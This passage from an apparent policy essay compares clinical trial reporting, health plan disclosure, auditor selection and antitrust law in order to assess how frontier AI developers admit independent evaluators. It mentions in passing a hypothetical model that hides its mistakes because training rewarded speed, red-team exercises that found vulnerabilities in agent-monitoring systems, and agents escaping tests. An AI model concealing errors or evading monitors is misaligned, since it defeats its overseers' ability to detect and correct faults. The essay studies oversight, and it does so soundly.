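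Fear of fines is a weak explanation for the American figures. DeVito and colleagues estimate that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. Companies may still have feared the FDA because they need its permission to sell their products, whereas a university researcher may never apply to sell a drug.

The other explanation is that university researchers do not care about the register. They build careers on journal articles, and posting a table of results on a government website earns them little credit. Goldacre's team searched for 100 randomly chosen trials that were missing from the European register and found 46 in journals and five in other publications. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, a Swiss study of 103 completed trials, found that companies posted 53.8% of their results on a register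 and academic investigators posted 2.6%, but both groups published about half of their trials in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) likewise found journal articles for 69% of 1,091 trials and posted results for 46%.

Swiss academics were as open as companies when measured by journal articles, though the sample included only 26 company trials. The theories of value help explain why the academics published where they did. A university's reputation depends heavily on research that other academics read and cite, so its staff have more reason to write an article than to satisfy a regulator.

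But an article is a poor substitute for a posted result. Registers require sponsors to report every outcome they planned to measure, and earlier studies found that posted results describe side effects more completely than articles do. Journals also tend to receive or accept the more striking findings. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which the odds of publication were 2.8 times as high for statistically significant results. A researcher who publishes only in journals may therefore unintentionally help to hide failed treatments.

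The pattern of missing results can help show whether a sponsor lacked willingness or *capacity*, meaning the staff, money and systems needed for a check. A sponsor that lacks capacity should fail to report good results about as often as bad ones, while one that is unwilling to expose its failures should fail to report bad results more often. Neither of the two large studies compared missing results with posted ones in this way, so they show that universities reported less, but not that they were less willing to expose failures.

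### Universities under parliamentary pressure

Most UK universities are charities, but they depend heavily on public money, so politicians can embarrass them. In 2013, a House of Commons committee recommended ways to make clinical trial results public. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, wrote in *When politicians talk clinical trials* (2019) that universities and regulators had ignored the recommendations and that little had changed five years later.

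In January 2019, the committee's chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to more than 50 universities and other public sponsors. He told them to post their missing results by the summer and warned that the committee would call the worst performers to a public hearing. Progress was slow at first. Almost eight months later, Lamb complained that "two-thirds compliance is not enough" (TranspariMED, 2019).

*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 large universities. The average university had posted 29% of its due results on the European register by October 2018 and 91% by June 2021. That average gives a university with one trial the same weight as a university with 60. If every trial counts equally, the share rose from 51% to 93%, a smaller but still impressive rise. The number of trials with results known to be due grew from 232 to 796.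 Universities had finished more trials, and they may also have corrected old entries that wrongly listed trials as unfinished.

Nobody fined the universities. Researchers and campaigners were also pressing them to report, so the committee may not deserve all the credit. But a recent assessment found that 26 major European research institutions, which had the same duty to report but received no letters from Lamb, had posted an average of only 28% of their results. Austria raised its reporting rate from 26% to 65% in less than two years, and TranspariMED's *Missing clinical trial data* (2022) credits the country's regulator. Across the whole European register, reporting rose from 50% in 2018 to 84%, according to *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center* (2024). Non-commercial reporting can therefore rise above the 11% found in Goldacre's study.

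The British case also shows that capacity partly depends on willingness. Universities that had posted few results for years found the staff to post hundreds once their leaders faced public criticism. Imperial College London, for example, began running workshops for researchers and reminding them when results were due. Large universities, at least, could have afforded this work earlier, but nobody in charge had made it a priority.

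Written policies changed less than behaviour. The average score for how well a university's policy matched international good practice rose from 2.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. King's College London had no verifiable change in its policy but went from reporting half of its 12 due trials to all 69. Southampton's policy scored zero in both years, yet the university had posted seven of its eight due results by 2021. This is the reverse of decoupling, since practice improved while the official policy stayed the same, and an outsider who judged these universities by their documents would have underrated them.

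The universities did not become more open in general. Lamb's letters covered only drug trials, which the European rule also covered. Keestra and colleagues report that UK universities had posted results for only 10.2% of their trials on the American register by October 2020. Those trials included tests of other treatments, for which British universities usually had no legal duty to post results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* concludes that such trials greatly outnumber drug trials and can be just as important. The universities had the staff and skills to post more results by then, so their failure to do so suggests that they did only what Parliament had asked.

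### What sponsors post

A document posted on a trial register may not contain the trial's results. A newer European law, in force since 2022, moved trials to a second register and let national regulators punish sponsors that fail to report. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner, 2026) summarises a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due there. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had not published substantive results for the other 98. The researchers found that 47 documents posted as results left out the number of patients, some of the main outcomes or both.

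Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, led the study, which other scientists had not yet reviewed. His team checked for only two of the 24 items that the law requires, so the true compliance rate is probably lower. Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* (2026) adds that the sample was too small to compare companies with universities. Companies' lead on the old register might therefore have disappeared or grown on the new one.

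Companies may also be better at choosing what to leave out. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reports that companies take more care than academic sponsors to remove commercially confidential and personal information from trial documents. Removing patients' details protects their privacy, but a company that uploads every document on time can still hide more than a university that uploads complete documents late. The same problem would arise if an AI developer always admitted evaluators but used its redaction rights heavily.

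Regulators have been slow to punish anyone. By 2022, seven EU countries could fine sponsors up to €250,000 (Health Action International, *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe*, 2022), but Citeline found no sanctions for failing to report on the new register. In March 2026, nine years after the clearer rule took effect, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 American sponsors and investigators to ask for "voluntary compliance" (Wicks and Clissold, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026) reports that nearly 30% of the studies most likely to fall under the law still had no posted results.

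### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

American health plans faced a choice closer to the one AI developers face. In the 1990s, many health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that provide care through a chosen group of doctors and hospitals, sent data on their quality to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA). The committee scored each plan on matters such as preventive care, and each year the plan could decide whether to make its scores public.

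McCormick and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, used data from 1997 to 1999 to see which health plans stopped disclosing their quality-of-care scores the following year. The plans with the worst scores were at least three times as likely to withdraw as those with the best. Up to half of the participating plans withdrew in some years, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group whose researchers worked on the study.

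Lack of capacity cannot easily explain this selective pattern. The plans had already collected the data and published scores once, so letting the committee publish the next set would have taken little extra effort. Their withdrawal suggests that they did not want to be seen doing badly. They also seem to have expected that customers would not treat silence as a sign of poor quality, although disclosure theory predicts that customers should.

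Withdrawals can make an industry look better. Suppose 90 plans fall into three equal groups, with scores of 50, 60 and 70, for an average of 60. If 60% of the worst group, 40% of the middle group and 20% of the best group stop publishing, the average published score rises to 62 even though no patient receives better care.

The committee later gave plans more to lose by refusing to publish their scores. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) quotes the committee's spokesman, who said the study relied on old data. He said that since 1999 plans had needed to make their scores public to gain accreditation, which helped them attract customers, and that only five plans declined to have their rankings listed between 2001 and 2002. He had an interest in defending the scheme, and plans that never sought accreditation could still keep their scores private. But if his figure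 is right, a voluntary scheme stopped most withdrawals by making publication a condition of accreditation.

In *Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (2005), Ginger Jin found that HMOs were less likely to disclose their quality in highly competitive markets. She concluded that they used disclosure to distinguish themselves from rivals. Another good score does less to set a plan apart when several good plans have already published theirs. This gives some reason to doubt that competition between AI developers will make them publish their test results, though choosing a health plan is very different from choosing an AI model.

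Ownership may have affected disclosure indirectly. David Himmelstein and colleagues found in *Quality of Care in Investor-Owned vs Not-for-Profit HMOs* (1999) that investor-owned plans scored lower than nonprofit ones on all 14 measures of care they examined. Since low-scoring plans withdrew from disclosure more often, investor-owned plans probably had more reason to withdraw. That would not make them more secretive than nonprofit plans with equally low scores.

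### How much does ownership predict?

In 2018, companies were much more likely than other sponsors to comply with reporting requirements on the European trial register. They were also more likely to report on time in the United States, though the difference was smaller. In the small Swiss study, being a company did not predict journal publication. The studies disagree on the size of the difference, but none supports the idea that a nonprofit or public mission makes an organisation report more reliably.

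Differences in reporting are weak evidence that companies are more willing to be tested. A company's advantage in reporting may come from its compliance department and its need for a regulator's approval, and a nonprofit could have both. A fair test would offer the same voluntary inspection to companies, nonprofits and public bodies of similar size and quality in the same market, and pay the costs for all of them. If the nonprofits joined as often as the companies, capacity would probably explain the differences in reporting. If they still refused more often, indifference or fear of embarrassment would be a more likely explanation.

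The test would also have to track what members did after joining. The health plans joined a scheme and then withdrew their scores, while the British universities eventually met a duty they had not chosen. Counting members alone would have made the health plans look more open than the universities.

Medical research suggests checking whether an AI developer has the people and systems to host evaluators before treating its absence from a scheme as refusal. A small public laboratory might lack a security team to supervise outsiders or engineers to prepare its models for testing, and a government that wanted it to take part could pay for these staff. OpenAI, Google and Meta have far more money and staff than almost any university, so lack of capacity would be a poor excuse for turning evaluators away.

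## What holds back organisations that agree to testing in principle?

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford to host evaluators, and by mid-September 2026 both had promised to admit them. They then spent weeks negotiating what the evaluators could see and publish. Organisations that promise testing may also disagree about who chooses and pays the tester, be unwilling to trust rivals with their models, or find that competition law restricts cooperation.

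### The fight over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly begun to change.

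Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that past evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports and said it normally redacted only confidential information. Reuters had also seen a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The two sides may have been describing similar terms, since a company that decides what counts as confidential can control much of a report without approving all of it.

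The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators at work. A second would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The best evidence of a danger can also be a trade secret. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model hides its mistakes because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly. Competitors would want to know exactly how the developer calculates that reward, but readers need some account of it to judge whether the developer has fixed the problem. The developer could reasonably remove the formula from the report, but removing the whole explanation would leave readers not knowing why the model hides its mistakes.

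In September, evaluators set out their own demands in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The terms met several of these demands, but the talks had already shifted a week earlier, so METR's public proposal was probably not what changed Anthropic's mind.

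### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only METR's six staff are in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has also named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as an embedded evaluator, but in October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

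Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic accepting that it "cannot veto" METR's publications. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four evaluators in November, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the large differences between those terms.

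| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | METR decides | Narrow, predefined categories; METR may dispute redactions in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Covered by that approval |
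| Faculty at Anthropic | Not settled in October | Not settled in October | Not settled in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
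| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI expects public reports | OpenAI's general practice: it removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | OpenAI expects public reports | The same general practice |
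| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published | The same general practice |

The companies differ most in how evaluators can talk to staff. Anthropic lets its employees share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except in the three excluded categories. At OpenAI, evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand summary of NPR reporting. Evaluators can ask to speak to others, but must involve OpenAI's management first. They also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages.

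Under a further restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the system's logs have a gap, Apollo can report the shutdown. If the logs have disappeared, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's claim. This restriction keeps rumours out of the report, but it may also keep out an embarrassing fact that only staff know.

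OpenAI defends the limits by saying that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, which is a fair description of a pilot. However, Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees can usually talk to colleagues without management's permission. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its criticism on this point.

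Evaluators may soften a report even when nobody can veto it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters reports that they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

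An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has to consider its next investigation as well as the current one. If METR publishes a harsh report, the developer may refuse to let it in after a worse accident. That risk would be much smaller if developers had to admit evaluators after every serious incident.

OpenAI does let evaluators publish some unfavourable findings. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. In both exercises, the testers looked for faults that the company could repair quickly. OpenAI would find it harder to tolerate a report that it should not release its most valuable model.

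### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, while it was still finalising its contracts with evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

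Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety where outsiders could not see. OpenAI disputed this description. It pointed to its forthcoming contracts and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

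Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator about an undisclosed fault may be helping the investigation and breaking a confidentiality rule in the same message. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair because there is no public information on what the three shared, whether OpenAI had authorised them to share it, or how it treated similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators.

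The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who cannot tell which conversations are safe will probably say less to every evaluator. Anthropic's staff can tell more easily, because their rule specifies what they must not share and allows the rest. OpenAI's approved list makes this clear only to the people on it.

### Shopping for a friendly tester

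A developer that picks its own tester can get a favourable result without bribing or threatening anyone. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains how. It considers someone who wants others to adopt a product or idea and can choose its certifier, such as a standards body. Some certifiers care mostly about users, while others give more weight to the applicant's profit.

In a simplified version of the model, users would gain a + b from a product. They already know a, which reflects the developer's public record. Only a certifier can discover b. A certifier with leniency t approves the product if

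a + b ≥ −t

A strict certifier has a leniency of 0 and approves only products that benefit users. A certifier with a leniency of 4 also approves products that harm users by up to 4. Users know how lenient each certifier is, and they adopt an approved product only if they expect at least to break even on average. The developer therefore looks for the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the product.

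Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. Among approved products, b ranges from −a − t to 10, so users expect an average benefit of (10 + a − t)/2. They will adopt an approved product if t is at most 10 + a. Hazel and Elm are invented developers whose public records are so poor that nobody would use their products without approval.

| | Hazel | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Public record (a) | −2 | −6 |
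| Chance that a strict certifier approves | 40% | 20% |
| Leniency of the friendliest certifier that users believe | 8 | 4 |
| Chance that this certifier approves | 80% | 40% |

Each developer doubles its chance of approval by shopping around for a certifier. Users lose out, because Hazel's approved products are worth nothing to them on average under the lenient certifier, compared with 4 under a strict one. Hazel can use a more lenient certifier than Elm because its better record means users need less persuading. If Elm offered users a concession worth 2 to them, such as a lower price or a warranty, it could use a certifier with a leniency of 6 and raise its chance of approval from 40% to 60%.

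For AI, this suggests that people should look closely at who tests a developer they already trust. Anthropic's reputation for caution might let it use a friendlier evaluator than Meta could. That doesn't mean it has, and Anthropic gives up more control in its agreement with METR than a company that only wanted approval would need to.

The model may overestimate how much users know about certifiers. Few people outside the industry could say whether Apollo Research is stricter than Accenture, so a developer might lose little by choosing the more lenient of the two. People harmed by someone else's use of an AI model also have no say in whether that person trusts the certificate. Certification by the planned standards authority would help only if its founders did not set lenient standards for themselves.

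### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have had to hire outside auditors since 1996. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

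Researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system for two years. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements at the same chimneys and pipes soon afterwards. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

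Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest in the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply recruited better people.

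The factories' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The auditors could not punish a factory themselves, but an honest report could lead the regulator to do so. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors were assigned at random, so they could not win clients by being lenient, and were paid centrally, so clients could not withhold their fees. Repeated measurements exposed auditors who invented numbers. An AI developer that paid into a common fund but still chose its own evaluator would copy only part of the scheme.

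The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers with working instruments should get similar readings from one chimney, but two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about whether a model might deceive its developer. A second evaluator could still check a sample of the first one's work, for example by rerunning tests and reading the same transcripts. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not poor judgement.

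### METR's donors and Accenture's client

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* adds that METR refuses money from employees of the developers it evaluates, and lists Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among its funders.

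A developer cannot punish METR by cutting its budget, but METR still depends on developers for access. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI let it use their models for free in its research. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Personal ties are another concern. METR employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its donors belong to the effective altruism movement, as do many people who worry about AI risk. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These ties could make METR too sympathetic to Anthropic's view of which dangers matter. Excluding everyone who has worked at a leading developer would solve that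 problem but also exclude many people who understand how such companies train models.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation, but Accenture also makes money by helping other companies use Claude. When the two companies expanded that business in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture could lose consulting work if it reported that Claude was unsafe, even if Anthropic never complained.

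Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may not depend on them in the way a small evaluator would. But it has an interest in Claude's success that a strict reading of the rule would forbid. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

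Anthropic cited urgency as its reason for paying Faculty directly and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Commercial ties other than payment could also matter, as Goodfire's position shows. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal suggests some independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

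Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license evaluators as Independent Verification Organizations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Anthropic and OpenAI both supported two bills on these organisations that California's governor recently signed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains a similar provision.

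A licence would exclude incompetent evaluators, but developers could still choose the most lenient of the licensed ones. Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval under the old system, and they still reported false readings. To prevent this, a public body or common fund would have to assign the evaluators. With so few qualified evaluators, purely random assignment would sometimes send a biologist to inspect a monitoring system, so evaluators would have to be drawn from those with the right expertise.

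### Rivals that buy each other's products

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude in summer 2025 after a dispute about competing products. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* summarises reports by Wired and TechCrunch that give both sides. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models in programming, writing and safety.

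Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It objected that OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, although Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI responded that comparing models was standard practice in the industry. It said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for evaluation and safety work.

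The companies disagreed more about the purpose of the comparisons than about whether they should take place. If OpenAI tests how Claude responds to a request for help with a cyberattack, the answers may reveal a danger that Anthropic has missed, but they may also show OpenAI how to improve its own model. A contract can forbid OpenAI from using the answers to improve its model, but Anthropic could not easily tell whether OpenAI's engineers had learned something from reading them.

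Anthropic was already wary of supplying rivals. It had cut off Windsurf, a maker of programming tools that OpenAI was rumoured to be buying, and Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The researchers who ran the 2025 exchange were keener to cooperate. In iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hopes that such testing will become a "regular practice", and OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba says competition should not prevent it. However, safety researchers do not usually decide which competitors their company supplies.

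### Can a shared evaluator keep secrets?

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that METR uses to keep one developer's secrets from another. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased model by a codename. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who are collaborating with Anthropic on other projects.

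Despite these precautions, Anthropic did not share its models' architecture, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details when they are important enough, after internal approval. METR has also had security problems. In August 2026, it disclosed that attackers had stolen a digital key to publicly available models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information, but a developer would still worry about sharing its most valuable secrets.

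Secrecy can also harm safety. If METR's team at Anthropic discovers a new way for agents to escape from a test, it may be unable to warn METR's team at OpenAI. An agreement could let evaluators describe dangers to each other without naming the developer or revealing how it trains its models. But there are so few developers that a rival might still guess where the warning came from.

Staffing also limits how far developers can insist on separate teams, whose members work for only one developer at a time. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and it would need 54 to place a separate team of six at each of nine developers. This arrangement would protect secrets, but METR would have to hire more people or leave some developers out.

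### What American competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal in themselves, or *per se*, including those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. In these cases, a prosecutor has to prove only that the rivals made the agreement, and they cannot defend it by showing that it did some good. Individuals can go to prison for the worst offences.

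Courts judge most other agreements, usually including those to exchange information, case by case under the *rule of reason*. They ask how much an agreement harms competition, what benefits it brings, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even exchanging prices is not automatically illegal, although it can help companies to fix them.

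Sharing safety test results should be easier to defend under competition law than sharing prices, because customers benefit when developers learn about a fault and repair it, and each developer still decides what to sell and when. The legal risk grows if the results reveal a rival's release date or the abilities of an unreleased model, because a developer that knows its rival is far behind has less reason to hurry or cut its prices. An independent evaluator could reduce this risk by reporting only the fault.

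An agreement to delay products carries more legal risk, because it resembles an agreement to limit output. If three developers promised each other to release nothing for six months, customers would have fewer models to choose from and the developers could charge more for old ones. The developers would say they had acted for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

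Companies have also been accused of cooperating to make products worse. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American car makers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An antitrust exemption for any agreement about safety could therefore protect developers that had agreed to do too little on safety.

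| Arrangement between developers | Likely treatment | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results on faults and safeguards | Case by case, usually defensible | Revealing prices, release dates or unreleased abilities |
| Writing a common testing standard | Case by case | Large members designing it to exclude a rival |
| Each promising not to release a model that fails an independent test | Uncertain, probably case by case if it is part of a real testing scheme | A prosecutor calling it an agreement to limit output |
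| Agreeing to slow development or delay releases generally | Possibly illegal in itself | Treatment as an agreement to limit output, whatever its purpose |

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how a safety standard can exclude a rival. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to shield the steel company that had organised this from antitrust liability. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote a standard that only a company of their size could afford to meet, a smaller developer could bring a similar case. The three companies would face less legal risk if the authority used published criteria and let developers, evaluators and users outside the founding group vote on them.

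### Is the law a barrier or an excuse?

Companies used to have official guidance on these questions. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department published guidelines for collaboration between competitors, under which they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date, and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In early 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance, but no final replacement is known.

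When the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, lawyers became more cautious, though the law did not change. The leading AI developers may have lost less protection than it seems. The guidelines' safety zone generally covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each relevant market, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together probably have far more than that in any market for frontier models.

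The National Cooperative Research and Production Act still offers some protection from antitrust law. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research case by case. Members that notify the government of their project also face only actual damages if they lose a private antitrust lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint programme of safety tests could plausibly qualify. It does not generally protect agreements to restrict what members sell.

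Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, objected to Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption, while OpenAI thought developers didn't need one. The disagreement is smaller if people separate testing from slowing down. OpenAI is right that developers can test models and write a fair standard under existing law. Amodei has a stronger case for asking permission if competitors want to agree on how fast to advance. But an enforcer has good reason to be suspicious when the largest companies in a market ask to slow down together, because they could use the agreement to protect their lead.

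Competition law is mostly an excuse for not testing jointly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and METR has examined both companies' models for years. A developer can admit an evaluator, give it access to staff or let it publish without any agreement with a competitor. The disputes over Apollo's interviews and Accenture's fees do not involve competition law.

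Antitrust law is a real obstacle to an agreement among developers to delay their products together. A developer can reduce its uncertainty by asking the Justice Department whether it would bring a case against the plan, a procedure called a business review. A developer that blames the law for keeping it out of a testing scheme, but has never requested a review, probably has another reason. Even after a favourable answer, a customer or competitor could still sue. Congress could remove that risk by requiring each developer to hold back any model that failed a test, because the companies would then be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with their rivals.
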